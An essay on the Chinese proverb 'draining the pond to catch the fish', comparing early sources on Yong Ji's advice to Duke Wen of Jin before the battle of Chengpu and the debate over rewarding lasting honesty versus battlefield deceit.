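# Draining the pond to catch the fish: the Chinese parable of short-termism

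## The story and the battle behind it

"Draining the pond to catch the fish" (竭泽而渔, *jié zé ér yú*) is a Chinese proverb about taking everything now and leaving nothing for later. It comes from a story about the advice given to Duke Wen, who ruled the northern state of Jin from 636 to 628 BCE, before the battle of Chengpu in 632 BCE, where Jin defeated the powerful southern state of Chu. The story appears in the Lüshi chunqiu, a compendium of political and philosophical essays compiled about 239 BCE, nearly four centuries after the battle, under Lü Buwei, chancellor of the state of Qin. It is in the chapter Yi Shang, which is about rewarding rightly, and the speaker uses the pond to argue against deceit in war.

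### The story in Yi Shang

The tale is only a few lines long in Chinese. Cai Zhemao (蔡) quotes all of it in *從故宮藏〈子犯編鐘〉談子犯的功勞與形象*, an article on the duke's strategist Hu Yan.

Duke Wen is about to fight Chu at Chengpu. He summons his maternal uncle Hu Yan, whom the story calls Jiu Fan ("Uncle Fan"), and asks what they can do when Chu has many troops and they have few. Hu Yan answers that a ruler with many ceremonies to perform never has enough refinement, and a ruler with many battles to fight never has enough deceit. He advises the duke to simply deceive Chu.

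The duke repeats this to another adviser, Yong Ji. If you drain a pond to fish, Yong Ji replies, how could you fail to catch anything? But next year there will be no fish. If you burn a thicket to hunt, how could you fail to catch anything? But next year there will be no game. Deceit may get by for now, but afterwards there is no doing it again, so it is not a lasting method. (The word for "pond", *ze*, also covers marshes.)

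Duke Wen follows Hu Yan's advice and defeats Chu at Chengpu, but when he hands out rewards at home, he ranks Yong Ji first. His attendants object that the victory came from Hu Yan's plan, and that it may be wrong to use a man's advice and then rank him lower. The duke answers that Yong Ji's advice serves a hundred generations, while Hu Yan's served a single occasion. The story ends with an approving remark from Confucius.

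The story contains no description of the deception, no troop numbers, and no mention of Yong Ji's office or family. He also proposes no battle plan of his own. Any retelling that includes these details has added them.

### A book full of borrowed stories

Lü Buwei wanted a book that covered everything. According to the Shiji, the great history of the Han period, as quoted in Tanaka's (田中) *『呂氏春秋』の形成*, he had his retainers write down what each of them had heard and assembled the results into more than 200,000 words on heaven and earth, the myriad things, and past and present. The publisher of Knoblock and Riegel's *The Annals of Lü Buwei*, a complete English translation, notes that this breadth preserved several systems of thought that survive almost nowhere else.

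Lü Buwei's *Lü Shi Chun Qiu* has three parts. In *Old Stories No Longer Told*, Van Els (2017) describes them as Almanacs, which match human activity to the seasons, Examinations, which are mostly about government, and Discussions, a looser set of passages on exemplary rulers. Later editors rearranged the book; Tanaka notes that the Almanacs now come first, whereas the Shiji has them last. Yi Shang is chapter 72 of 160 in the modern numbering, in the second of the eight Examinations.

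Writers of the time argued by telling stories. In *Between History and Philosophy*, Van Els and Queen (2017) define the anecdote as a brief, freestanding account of a single event, usually involving historical figures, and regard it as an essential tool of persuasion in early China. The same anecdote could support several arguments, and its details changed as it was retold.

Duke Wen's siege of the town of Yuan is a good example, and van Els follows it through six early texts. In 635 BCE the Zhou king, nominal sovereign of all the states, gives Yuan to the duke, but the townspeople refuse to accept him. He lays siege and commits himself to taking the town within a fixed number of days. When the time runs out, his officers beg him to wait because of reports that Yuan is about to surrender. He marches away, because he would rather lose a town than his reputation for keeping his word. Yuan then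 surrenders anyway.

The details differ between versions. The deadline is three, five, seven or ten days. In the Zuozhuan, the main narrative history of the period, the army has gone only a day's march when the town submits. In the Lüshi chunqiu, the duke stays away until the following year, then returns and vows not to go home until he has Yuan. A second place, Wei, also gives him its allegiance when people there hear how trustworthy he is. Lü Buwei's compilers used this version in a chapter on how a ruler can exploit his subjects' desires. Van Els finds the choice slightly odd, because the duke's merit in the story is restraining his own desires, and the next chapter is about trustworthiness.

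So the Lüshi chunqiu has Duke Wen giving up a siege to keep a promise in one story and winning his greatest battle by deceit in another. The compilers do not seem to have minded the inconsistency, since each story only had to illustrate the point of its own chapter. In *History and Fiction*, a thesis on stories about Duke Wen and his fellow hegemons, Milburn found the same tales in philosophers and historians of very different persuasions. The story of Yong Ji was also reused in this way. The Han Feizi, the book ascribed to the philosopher Han Fei, retells it in different words, with the burned woods but without the pond, in order to attack its moral.

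### Chengpu in the Zuozhuan

The Zuozhuan records events year by year, dating them by the reigns of the dukes of Lu, a small eastern state. It places the battle of Chengpu in the twenty-eighth year of Duke Xi. The Chinese text for that year and the one before it, in the Chinese Text Project's *僖公*, is far longer than the parable and covers many more events.

Before he became duke, Wen spent nineteen years in exile as Prince Chong'er, moving from state to state with a few followers, including Hu Yan. One of his hosts was King Cheng of Chu. In *Tales From Jìn*, Henry translates the version of this visit in the Guoyu, an early collection of speeches and stories arranged by state. After a lavish banquet, the king asks how the prince will repay him if he ever returns to rule Jin. Chong'er says that Chu already has everything Jin could offer. When the king presses him, he promises that if their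 armies ever meet, he will withdraw three stages, each a day's march, before fighting. Ziyu, the king's chief minister, wants to have Chong'er killed, but the king refuses.

In the winter of 633 BCE, Chu and four allies besieged the state of Song, which appealed to Jin for help. The Jin officer Xian Zhen saw an opportunity to repay favours, rescue a friend and win supremacy. Hu Yan proposed attacking Cao, which had just become Chu's ally, and Wei, which had a new marriage tie with Chu. He expected that Chu would have to go to their rescue and leave Song alone.

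Jin invaded Wei and Cao in the spring, captured the ruler of Cao and gave land from both states to Song. The king of Chu told Ziyu to leave Song and not to pursue the Jin army. Ziyu insisted on a battle, and the angry king gave him only a small force. Ziyu then offered to lift the siege of Song if Jin restored the rulers of Wei and Cao. Xian Zhen proposed that Jin secretly promise the two states their restoration, so that they would break with Chu, and detain Ziyu's envoy to provoke him. Both states broke with Chu, and Ziyu lost his temper and pursued the Jin army, which retreated.

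The Jin officers were ashamed that their ruler was backing away from another ruler's subject, especially when the Chu troops were worn out. Hu Yan replied that whether an army is strong or worn out depends on whether it is in the right, not on how long it has been in the field. The duke would never have got this far without Chu's kindness, and a retreat of three stages was how to repay it. To turn their backs on that kindness and "eat our words" would put Jin in the wrong. If Chu also went home, Jin would have what it wanted. If Chu kept coming, a subject would be attacking a ruler who had given way, and Chu would be in the wrong. Jin withdrew the three stages. The Chu soldiers wanted to stop, but Ziyu would not let them.

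The armies of Jin and Chu met in the fourth month of 632 BCE. Jin had seven hundred chariots, with Song, Qi and Qin on its side. One Jin commander covered his horses in tiger skins and charged the contingents of Chen and Cai, Chu's allies. They ran, and Chu's right wing collapsed. On the other flank, Hu Mao, commander of Jin's upper army, raised two great banners and fell back with them, while Luan Zhi had chariots drag brushwood to fake a rout. Chu's left wing charged after them. Xian Zhen struck it from the side with the central army, Hu Mao and his deputy Hu Yan closed in, and the left wing broke too. Ziyu saved Chu's centre by holding it back.

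The Jin army spent three days eating the grain Chu had left behind. Duke Wen then presented the Zhou king with a hundred captured chariots and a thousand foot soldiers, and the king formally appointed him chief of the lords. Historians call this position hegemon. The hegemon led the other states in practice, while the Zhou king remained their nominal sovereign.

### Hu Yan with the roles reversed

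Yong Ji appears nowhere in either year. Neither does a council about deceit, or a dispute over who deserved the credit.

Hu Yan, who tells the duke to cheat in Yi Shang, appears often in the Zuozhuan as almost the opposite kind of man. He defends an unpopular retreat to sceptical officers, arguing that Jin owes Chu a debt and must keep its word. In the entry for the previous year, he repeatedly holds the duke back from war because the people do not yet understand righteousness, trust or ritual. Duke Wen teaches them trust through the siege of Yuan, which is the most famous story of his honesty and, on this account, followed Hu Yan's advice.

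Jin used deceit at Chengpu. The brushwood trick is a clear example, and Xian Zhen's secret promises to Cao and Wei are arguably worse. But nobody in the Zuozhuan attributes either to Hu Yan, although he fought in the attack that followed the feigned flight. "The gentleman", the voice in which the author usually passes verdicts, judges that Jin had managed to attack by means of virtue.

Even the parable's opening premise is uncertain. Cai accepts "Chu has many, we have few" as the story's one factual statement, but the Zuozhuan gives no figure for Chu's army. It does record that the king of Chu deliberately kept Ziyu short of troops and that Jin had three other states on its side. Duke Wen may have been outnumbered, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

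### What Hu Yan put on his bells

Bronze bells that Hu Yan commissioned, now owned by the National Palace Museum in Taipei, are a source much closer to the events. They carry his courtesy name, Zifan. Their inscription commemorates three achievements: the duke's return to his state, the campaign against Chu, and the securing of the Zhou king's throne. According to its account of Chengpu, Zifan and the duke of Jin led the six armies of the west against Chu with great success, and Chu lost its army.

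The wording almost makes Hu Yan the duke's equal. Cai thinks that would have been improper and takes the word for "and" (及) to mean "took part", so that Hu Yan joined a campaign the duke led. Another line says that the lords of other states presented fine metal "at Zifan's place". Cai would expect such gifts to go to the duke, who could then pass some on, and infers that Hu Yan's standing was exceptional. These are a man's boasts on his own bells and may be exaggerated, but they fit the Zuozhuan's main point that Hu Yan was at the centre of the victory. The lines on the battle don't mention a stratagem, a promise or Yong Ji.

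Cai goes on from the bells to question the traditional story of Chengpu more widely, beginning with the promise of the three-stage retreat. The Zuozhuan contains a suspiciously similar scene set decades later, in which another king of Chu asks a departing Jin prisoner how he will repay him. The prisoner politely evades the question, and when the king asks again, he says he will fight him honourably if they meet. Chong'er could also hardly have foreseen the battle years in advance. And when the officers complained about the retreat, the obvious reply was that Chong'er had given his word at the banquet, yet Hu Yan never mentions the banquet. Cai concludes that Hu Yan planned the retreat to lure Chu forward, and that the Zuozhuan turned it into a lesson about good faith.

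The duplicated scene is a strong point. The argument from Hu Yan's silence is weaker, because his speech mentions eating one's words, which makes little sense unless somebody had made a promise. Cai also cites a speech in the Guoyu in which Jin is about to flee Chengpu until a defector from Chu reveals how divided the enemy is. But the speaker is complaining that Chu keeps losing its talented men to Jin, so he had good reason to credit a defector.

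If Cai is right about the lure, Hu Yan did win by trickery, and the parable preserves a fact that the Zuozhuan covered up.

Cai thinks Yong Ji and his reward are probably a Confucian invention, partly because nothing is known of Yong Ji's life and partly because Confucius appears at the end of the story to comment. The modern scholar Chen Qiyou proposed that Yong Ji was the duke's son Prince Yong, who had a reputation for goodness. Cai replies that a son of the duke would never have passed judgement on his father's uncle, and suggests that a storyteller may have based the character on the prince's gentle image.

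The best evidence against the episode is a rival version in the Shiji. Duke Wen again comes home and hands out rewards, somebody objects that the wrong man is first, and the duke says he prefers lasting merit to a momentary gain. But in this version Hu Yan has Yong Ji's role and is rewarded first, because he had told the duke not to break faith. Xian Zhen, who had said that victory comes first in war, has Hu Yan's role and loses out.

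Milburn cautions against the common habit of keeping whatever sounds realistic in an ancient tale and dismissing the rest as embellishment. Cai's treatment of the retreat comes close to that, and the reason for the withdrawal is best left open. The doubts about Yong Ji do not depend on what sounds realistic. Jin's victory in 632 BCE, Hu Yan's large share in it and the duke's rise to hegemon can all be accepted as history. The feigned flight is plausible and rests on the Zuozhuan. The pond, the thicket and the prize-giving belong to a teaching story about a man who wins today and a man who thinks about next year, and early writers disagreed about which man was Hu Yan.

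## The case for Yong Ji: lasting gain and what rewards teach

Yong Ji objects to deceiving Chu because the trick cannot be repeated, not because it would fail. To defend him, one has to explain why a trick that works now would leave the duke worse off later.

### What the pond stands for

The fish represent whatever a ruler gets from other people, which in this case is a victory but could also be an alliance or a town's surrender. Draining the pond represents deceiving them, and next year represents the next time he needs something from people who remember what he did. Yong Ji does not say what the breeding stock represents, but trust is the obvious candidate. A lie works only on someone who believes it, and each lie that is discovered makes people less willing to believe the ruler. They then doubt his true statements too, and he loses the smaller, steadier gains he could have made honestly.

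Jin had a recent example in Duke Hui, Duke Wen's half-brother, who ruled from 650 to 637 BCE. He had promised rewards to the people at home and abroad who helped him to the throne, but broke his word once he had it. In the Guoyu chapter *Jin Yu 3*, the people sing a rhyme about deceivers who meet with deceit, and predict that a man who grows bold after gaining a state will come to grief. Qin, one of the parties he had cheated, captured him at the battle of Han in 645 BCE. By contrast, Yuan, a town Duke Wen had besieged, surrendered to him because its people believed him.

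An obvious objection, which the Han Feizi presses hard, is that Chu was an enemy at war, and a sensible general doesn't trust the enemy to begin with. But deceiving Chu also puts at risk the trust of other people who are watching. Liu Xiang's *Shuoyuan* (說苑), a collection of anecdotes from the first century BCE, uses the same image to make this point. Zhao Jianzi, a powerful minister of Jin, gives office to two worthy men, kills them, and then invites Confucius to visit. Confucius, whom Zhao has not yet deceived, gets as far as the Yellow River but turns back because of how Zhao treated the two men. He explains that if you drain a marsh to fish, dragons will not swim there.

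Apart from any loss of trust, deceit also becomes less effective because opponents adapt. The Huainanzi, a philosophical compendium from the court of Liu An, king of Huainan, in the second century BCE, remarks that hard armour brings sharper weapons and a finished wall brings siege engines. In the same way, a general who has heard about Chengpu will be suspicious of an army that runs away dragging brushwood. Hu Yan could reply that he would think of something else next time, but he partly admits the problem in his own maxim that a ruler with many battles to fight never has enough deceit. A ruler who relies on tricks has to keep finding new ones as opponents grow more suspicious.

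The strongest version of Yong Ji's argument allows that a second trick may be possible, but holds that each trick makes both the next one and honest dealing harder, until the losses outweigh the gain from the first trick. Whether they do depends on how large that gain was, which Yong Ji never discusses. Chang Li ("Lasting Benefit"), another chapter of the Lüshi chunqiu, says that a gentleman refuses even a doubled gain now if it does harm later, and also refuses lasting security if only his own descendants would enjoy it.

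### Using one man and honouring the other

Duke Wen uses Hu Yan's plan, but when he gives out rewards he ranks Yong Ji first, for advice that will serve a hundred generations. He does not pretend that Yong Ji helped to win the battle, and he still rewards Hu Yan.

This is baffling if a reward is payment for work done. Lü Buwei's compilers saw a reward as a kind of announcement. Dang Shang, a chapter on fitting rewards, compares the ruler to Heaven. People can't know Heaven directly, so they learn about it from the seasons and the stars. Ministers can't know their ruler directly either, so they learn about him from whom he rewards and punishes.

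Duke Wen is again the example. After returning from exile, he hands out rewards three times and leaves out a follower named Tao Hu. The duke explains that his highest rewards go to those who guided him by righteousness and ritual, the next to those who taught him to be good, and the last to those who opposed his wishes and kept pointing out his faults. He says Tao Hu would come first if the rewards were for hard work. A scribe at the Zhou court hears this and predicts that the duke will become hegemon.

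A second story in Dang Shang explains the thinking better, because the ruler in it has something to lose. An exiled prince of Qin tries to re-enter the country and claim the throne. The commander of one frontier pass turns him away, saying that he cannot serve two masters. At another pass, an officer named Jun Gai lets him in. The prince becomes duke and wants to punish the commander severely and reward Jun Gai richly. An adviser objects that many other Qin princes are living abroad, and that officers will compete to let them in if doing so makes a man rich. The duke pardons the commander and gives Jun Gai only a moderate rank. Dang Shang concludes that a ruler should not reward out of affection or punish out of hatred, but should consider what the reward or punishment will lead to.

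Duke Wen's decision is similar. He has already profited from Hu Yan's deceit and cannot undo the victory, but he can still decide how much to reward deceit at his court in future. On this reading, he can use Hu Yan's plan and honour Yong Ji's principle without contradiction, because the battle was an emergency, whereas the rewards set expectations for the next generation of advisers.

### How rewards form habits

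Yi Shang opens with a general theory, which the parable illustrates. Plants sprout in spring and drop their leaves in autumn because something makes them do so, and a ruler likewise makes people act through rewards and punishments. If he applies them rightly, loyalty, trust and affection spread, and over time become second nature. Yi Shang claims that even large rewards and harsh threats could not then turn people away from good conduct. If he applies rewards badly, treachery and greed become second nature just as thoroughly.

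Other thinkers in Qin also expected rewards to mould people. *Rewards and Punishments*, a chapter of the *Book of Lord Shang*, a manual of statecraft associated with the Qin reformer Shang Yang, recommends a single standard of reward so that the army will have no equal. Like *Yi Shang*, it predicts that rewards will become unnecessary once people know what the state wants of them. However, its system is meant to produce soldiers, while the one in *Yi Shang* is meant to produce people who keep faith.

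The parable serves as a warning within this theory. After the story, the compilers explain that a heavy reward changes how people behave, and that the new behaviour becomes settled. If that behaviour is deceit, success turns into ruin and victory into defeat. They add that a state full of deceivers cannot be safe, since danger also comes from within. This is a better argument than the pond, because it does not depend on Chu's feelings. Courtiers who see deceit earn the highest reward will deceive their colleagues and then the duke.

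They give poor evidence for it. They point out that many rulers have won battles but only five became hegemons, and they count Duke Wen among the five because he understood why he won. In their view, winning without understanding why is the same as not winning. Qin, for example, beat the Rong, peoples to its west, and then lost to Jin at Yao in 627 BCE. Chu beat the northern states and then lost to the south-eastern state of Wu at Boju in 506 BCE.

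Neither case shows that deceit, or rewards for deceit, caused the later defeat. Qin's most famous success against the Rong, usually dated to 623 BCE, came after Yao, so the compilers either had an earlier campaign in mind or got the order wrong. A Chu minister quoted by Liu Xiang attributes the defeat at Boju to the king of Wu's care for his men, since he lived plainly and shared their food. That explanation has nothing to do with whom Chu had rewarded. The compilers' readers may have been less demanding, because they were used to moral explanations of war. Zhang Gaoping (2013), in *《左傳》因果式敘事與以史傳經*, finds that the Zuozhuan explains battles more often by moral causes than by strategy, even though its author knew that planning wins them.

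The second story in Yi Shang is more relevant. Zhao Xiangzi, head of one of Jin's great families, is under siege in the city of Jinyang, where his enemy Zhi Bo has diverted a river against the walls. In Liu Xiang's account, the water stands only three planks below the top. Zhao's minister Zhang Mengtan slips out and persuades Zhi Bo's two allies to change sides, and together with Zhao they destroy him. Zhao then rewards five men and ranks Gao She first, though he had performed no great feat. Zhang Mengtan asks why, and Zhao replies that when his state was in danger and he himself in distress, only Gao She never failed in the courtesy a minister owes his ruler.

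Here too the man whose scheme saved everyone comes second. But Gao She had at least done something. He behaved well during a siege, when behaving badly was easy and perhaps even prudent, and a ruler who wants more of that has a reason to reward it. Yong Ji had only given an opinion. (The Han Feizi attacks this award as well.)

### Two verdicts from Confucius

Both stories end with praise from Confucius. He approves of Zhao Xiangzi without reservation, because by rewarding one man Zhao made every minister in the world afraid to be discourteous. He is more careful about Duke Wen, saying that the duke's deceit in a crisis was enough to drive off the enemy and that honouring the worthy afterwards was enough to repay virtue. Confucius adds that although the duke did not keep this up from beginning to end, it was enough to make him hegemon.

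The reservation limits the praise for the duke, who acted well after the battle but not before it. "Enough to make him hegemon" is also modest praise from a Confucian, for whom a hegemon ranked well below a true king.

Confucius is blunter in the Analects, the main collection of his sayings. Passage 14.15 describes Duke Wen as crafty and not upright, and Duke Huan of Qi, the hegemon before him, as upright and not crafty. It doesn't mention a prize that made up for the craftiness. The simpler explanation for the difference is that Confucius never made the remark in Yi Shang, though it is also possible that 14.15 sums up the duke's character while the remark assesses a single episode.

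Confucius was born about eighty years after Chengpu, so he could have heard of Duke Wen's awards. He could not have heard of Zhao Xiangzi's, because he died in 479 BCE and the siege of Jinyang ended in 453. The phrase "Confucius heard of this and said" was a stock way to finish an anecdote. It also closes a story in Stanford University's *Lǚ Shì Chūn Qiū 呂氏春秋 Springs and Autumns of Master Lǚ*, a set of extracts for students, in which a Jin official recommends his mortal enemy for one post and his own son for another, and Confucius praises his impartiality. The verdict on Duke Wen is best read as the compilers' own opinion, attributed to Confucius. The Analects is also a later compilation, but 14.15 does not have Confucius comment on events after his death.

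### Two Han retellings

Han dynasty writers kept the story's plot but changed its purpose. The scholars at Liu An's court put it in "Renjian", the Huainanzi's chapter on how human affairs turn into their opposites, and Liu Xiang put it in "Quanmou", the Shuoyuan's chapter on scheming.

| | Yong Ji's images | What deceit costs | What the story illustrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi chunqiu | Pond, then thicket | It cannot be done again | Rewards form habits |
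| Huainanzi | Burned forest only | It cannot be done again | A man without merit in the field may come first |
| Shuoyuan | Burned forest, then pond | It brings no return | Honest schemes outlast crooked ones |

The Huainanzi version strengthens both advisers' arguments. Hu Yan says that a gentleman cannot have too much good faith in matters of humanity and righteousness, or too much deceit in battle. This confines deceit to the battlefield and makes his advice far easier to defend. Yong Ji, who only objects in Yi Shang, now tells the duke to be upright (正), the quality that Analects 14.15 says the duke lacked. The duke now credits Yong Ji's advice with benefits for ten thousand generations, up from a hundred. Confucius does not appear. The Huainanzi then tells the story of Jinyang and concludes from the pair that righteousness is the root of human conduct and outranks even a victory that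 saves the state. This ranking of values replaces the theory of habits.

In the *Shuoyuan*, Yong Ji says that deceit can snatch a profit but afterwards brings no *bao* (報), a word for repayment between people who owe each other something. This wording fits the idea of trust better than the original does. Liu Xiang opens the chapter by distinguishing the schemes of a gentleman, who works for the public, from those of a petty man, who works for himself. He writes that sincere men flourish into later generations, while deceitful men perish in their own lifetimes.

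Liu Xiang's other stories make this hard to believe. In one, the duke of Zheng lists a neighbouring state's best ministers with offices for each, then buries the list outside its gate as though they had sworn an oath with him. Their ruler executes them all, and Zheng takes the state. In another, the king of Yue buys grain from Wu during a famine, refuses to sell any when Wu starves, and conquers it. Liu Xiang does not criticise the duke or the king. In the anecdote directly after Yong Ji's, Hu Yan encourages Duke Wen of Jin before the battle of Chengpu by explaining away a bad dream, with no mention of trickery.

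Quanmou also contains a well-known argument for rewarding foresight. A guest sees that his host's chimney is straight and has firewood stacked beside it, and advises him to bend the chimney and move the wood. The host ignores him. When the house catches fire, the neighbours put it out, and the host holds a feast for them. He gives the best seats to the men with the worst burns and does not invite the guest. A petitioner tells this story to the Han emperor on behalf of a man who had warned the emperor early about a family with too much power, and the emperor gives the man silk and a post.

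The resemblance to Yong Ji is only partial. The host would have prevented the fire by listening, but Duke Wen would still have faced Chu's army if he had listened to Yong Ji.

### Honesty or hypocrisy

If ministers learn what their ruler wants from his rewards, they also learn it from his actions, and at Chengpu the duke followed Hu Yan's advice. An ambitious courtier might well conclude from the duke's solution that the best career lies in speaking for principle while somebody else arranges the deceit. Yong Ji took no risk, and the duke gave up nothing for his advice, because he ignored it. The loyal commander in Qin is a much better model, because he had shut a gate against his future ruler.

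The Lüshi chunqiu contains a more radical version of this worry. In the chapter Chang Li, the lord Bocheng Zigao gives up his fief and becomes a farmer when the sage Yu comes to power. He tells Yu that people did good without rewards under the earlier ruler Yao, but that rewards and punishments are now frequent and people fight over profit. If he is right, people who are rewarded for honesty mostly learn to want rewards.

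The award also does nothing about the damage outside Jin, since other states could see how Jin had won and had little reason to care who was ranked first at its ceremony. At best it limits the damage inside Jin by showing advisers that deceit does not win first place. That has some value, but it would persuade people only if the duke then acted accordingly. Henry describes him as supremely gifted at showy public acts of virtue and not always able to hide his ambitions, which roughly describes a hypocrite. But Henry also says people remembered the duke for carrying out all his promises and threats.

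The Zuozhuan records that in 630 BCE Jin and Qin besieged Zheng together, but Qin made a separate peace and went home. Hu Yan wanted to attack the departing army. Duke Wen refused, because Qin had helped him to his throne, and he thought it inhumane to harm a man whose strength he had used and unwise to lose an ally. This time he rejected Hu Yan's advice even though it meant giving up a chance to attack, which is better evidence that he valued Yong Ji's view than the reward was. Hu Yu-chen (2013), in *《左傳‧秦晉殽之戰》外交辭令之探析*, treats this episode and the battle of Yao as two parts of one conflict. The year after Duke Wen's death, a Qin army marched past Jin to surprise Zheng, and Jin's commanders, at Xian Zhen's urging, ambushed it at Yao on its way home.

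## The case against him: without victory there is no next year

The Han Feizi has four chapters of objections (難, *nan*), in which somebody tells a well-known story and then criticizes it. The first, "Nan yi" (chapter 36), begins with the story of Yong Ji. Its critic, whom the text calls only "someone", thinks Yong Ji's answer was useless and Duke Wen was foolish to reward it.

We can't be sure that the critic is Han Fei. In *Introduction*, which opens a volume on the philosopher, Goldin (2013) accepts most of the *Han Feizi* as genuine. But he warns against assuming that Han Fei wrote all of it or believed everything he wrote, because Han Fei adjusted his words to his audience. No one knows which version of the story came first, either. Han Fei died in 233 BCE, only about six years after Lü Buwei's compilers finished their work, so either book could be replying to the other, or both could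 be using an older tale.

### The critic's argument

In the Han Feizi, Yong Ji mentions only the burned forest, not the pond. Two smaller differences from Yi Shang matter more, because the critic relies on them. Hu Yan first says that a gentleman can't have too much loyalty and good faith, then adds that a battlefield can't have too much deceit. Yong Ji warns against deceiving "the people", a word missing from his speech in Yi Shang.

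He first argues that an answer should fit what the ruler asked, including how urgent the question was. The duke wanted to know how a small army could face a large one, and Yong Ji told him that a trick would not work twice. This is a fair complaint. An adviser can sometimes help his ruler by rejecting the question, but then Yong Ji should have told the duke to make terms or go home, and he advised neither.

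The critic then turns to the lasting gain that the duke admired so much. If Jin wins, the state is safe, its army is strong and its prestige is secure. No later opportunity could bring anything greater, so the duke need not worry that lasting gains won't follow. If Jin loses, the state falls, the duke dies and his name dies with him. A man trying to escape death today has no time to wait for the profit of ten thousand generations. Because that profit depends on today's victory, and the victory depends on deceiving the enemy, the critic concludes that the deception *is* the profit of ten thousand generations.

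He also argues that Hu Yan proposed deceiving only the enemy state, not the duke's own people, so it would do no harm if the deceit could never be repeated. This answers Yong Ji's warning about "the people", but not the version in Yi Shang, where Yong Ji objects to deceit in general.

The last objection is that the duke rewarded the two men in the wrong order. If he was rewarding merit, Hu Yan should have come first, because his plan beat Chu. If he was rewarding good words, Hu Yan had spoken those too, since he praised loyalty, which means caring for one's subordinates, and good faith, which means not deceiving one's people. Hu Yan therefore had two merits but was ranked below Yong Ji, who had none. This argument also depends on the version of the story. In Yi Shang, Hu Yan praises refinement in ceremonies and never mentions good faith, so he would have only one merit.

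### Paying for results

The same chapter attacks the reward at Jinyang, where Zhao Xiangzi put a courteous minister ahead of the man who had broken the siege. The critic points out that the flood had left turtles breeding in the kitchens and still nobody rebelled. A lord with that much support could easily have punished his insolent ministers, but he failed to, and then rewarded a man merely for not being insolent. The critic says that "Confucius" did not understand rewards here either.

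Both attacks rest on a strict theory of administration. A minister makes a proposal, and the ruler gives him a task that matches it, then rewards or punishes him according to the result. In another chapter, Marquis Zhao of Han falls asleep drunk, and the keeper of his hat covers him with a robe. The marquis punishes the keeper of the robe for neglecting his job and the keeper of the hat for doing someone else's. Yong Ji fails this standard because he proposed nothing that the duke could have tested.

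The Lüshi chunqiu would answer that a reward is meant to shape future conduct. The critic could accept that and still object that giving the first prize to untested advice will bring the court more of it. Neither book has evidence of which lesson the courtiers drew.

The Han Feizi is still not a defence of short-term thinking. It even has its own story about fish. Gongyi Xiu, chancellor of Lu, loves fish, and the whole state competes to give him some. He refuses them all, and explains to his puzzled brother that he does so because he loves fish. If he took them, he would owe favours, then bend the law, then lose his post, and after that nobody would give him fish and he could not afford to buy any. If he refuses, he can go on buying his own.

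Another chapter warns that attention to a small profit ruins a great one. Its example is the duke of Yu, who accepts a jade and fine horses from Duke Wen's father in return for letting the Jin army march through Yu to attack neighbouring Guo. Three years later Jin conquers Yu as well and takes back its gifts. Duke Wen's father remarks that the jade is unchanged, though the horses are older.

In these stories the patient choice is also the safe one. The critic claims that patience at Chengpu would have been fatal, and that claim needs checking.

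### Does a lost battle end a state?

The Han Feizi's opening chapter, a speech to the king of Qin that many scholars doubt Han Fei wrote, makes the same claim in general terms. The speaker says that Qi won five wars, then lost one battle and there was no Qi. But Qi recovered within about five years and was the last of Qin's rivals to fall. The speaker himself complains that Qin took Chu's capital and drove out its king, then made peace and let Chu gather its people again.

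Jin's own history doesn't help the critic either. Qin captured Duke Hui in 645 BCE but sent him home, and he went on ruling. Elsewhere in the Han Feizi, an envoy recalls that during Hui's reign the Qin army came within seventeen *li* (about seven kilometres) of Jin's capital. The envoy adds that Duke Wen later won at Chengpu with the same people. Chu, which lost at Chengpu, also survived and beat Jin at Bi in 597 BCE.

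Duke Wen may not even have had to fight, since the king of Chu had not wanted a battle and Jin had not marched south to save itself. If the duke had been defeated, he would probably have lost his allies and his chance to become hegemon, and he might have died, but Jin would probably have survived.

The critic's reasoning is sound where his premise holds, as it did for Han Fei. He came from the ruling house of Han, a small state that neighboring Qin annexed three years after his death. Goldin observes that the ruler imagined in the Lüshi chunqiu governs a united and uncontested realm, whereas the ruler in the Han Feizi is still one competitor among many. That difference may explain much of the quarrel, since a ruler surrounded by rivals can't count on having a next year.

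### The enemy comes back

Asking "What harm is done?" makes sense only if Jin would never need anything from Chu again. In the spring of 628 BCE, four years after Chengpu and while Duke Wen was still alive, Chu asked Jin for peace, and the Zuozhuan records that the two states began exchanging envoys.

The peace did not last, and what followed bears on Yong Ji's warning. Late in 627 a Jin army and a Chu army faced each other across a river. The Jin commander, Yang Chufu, offered to draw back so that Chu could cross and fight, or to cross himself if Chu drew back. The Chu general wanted to cross, but one of his officers, the son of the man who had lost at Chengpu, stopped him, saying that the men of Jin could not be trusted and would attack when the Chu army was halfway over. So Chu drew back instead. Yang Chufu announced that the Chu army had fled and went home, and the king of Chu had his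 general killed on a charge of taking bribes from Jin.

This is close to what Yong Ji predicted, since Chu no longer believed anything Jin said. (The officer gives no reason for his distrust, and may have been thinking of the ambush at Yao earlier that year as much as of Chengpu.) Deceit had made honest dealing harder, but Jin still fooled Chu a second time by exploiting that distrust.

In 579 BCE, half a century after Chengpu, Jin and Chu swore to stop fighting. Hua Yuan, a minister of Song, brought them together outside the west gate of his capital. Under the oath, recorded in the Chinese Text Project's *Cheng Gong Shi Er Nian*, they agreed not to attack each other, to help each other in disasters and to keep the roads open for envoys. If anyone harmed Chu, Jin would attack them, and Chu would do the same for Jin. Both sides called on the spirits to destroy the army of whoever broke the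 oath.

5000yan's *Battle of Yanling between Jin and Chu* calls the covenant an expedient. Jin wanted to be free to fight Qin and the Di, a northern people, and Chu had troubles at home. Three years later Chu prepared to march north again. When a colleague objected that they had just sworn an oath with Jin, the Chu minister of war, Prince Ce, replied that one advances when the enemy offers an opening, covenant or not. That is nearly the critic's position. Chu lost to Jin at Yanling the next year. But in the Han Feizi's own account of the battle, Prince Ce was too drunk to fight on after a servant brought him wine, which has little to do with broken oaths.

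Chu did later become a partner, and the critic was wrong to leave that out. It is much harder to show that the trick at Chengpu made Chu a worse partner, because by 579 the two states had given each other plenty of other reasons for suspicion.

### Who else was watching

The peace of 546 BCE, again at Song, brought in the smaller states as well. The Chu delegates came with armour under their clothes. Bo Zhouli, a refugee from Jin in Chu's service, begged them to take it off. He argued that the other lords submitted to Chu because they expected good faith from it, and that acting in bad faith would throw away what made them submit. Chu's chief minister replied that Jin and Chu had gone without good faith for a long time, and that good faith was of no use if Chu got what it wanted.

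The critic in "Nan yi" divides the world into two groups, one's own people and the enemy, and says one may deceive only the enemy. The critic has no answer to Bo Zhouli's argument, which is about people who belong to neither group.

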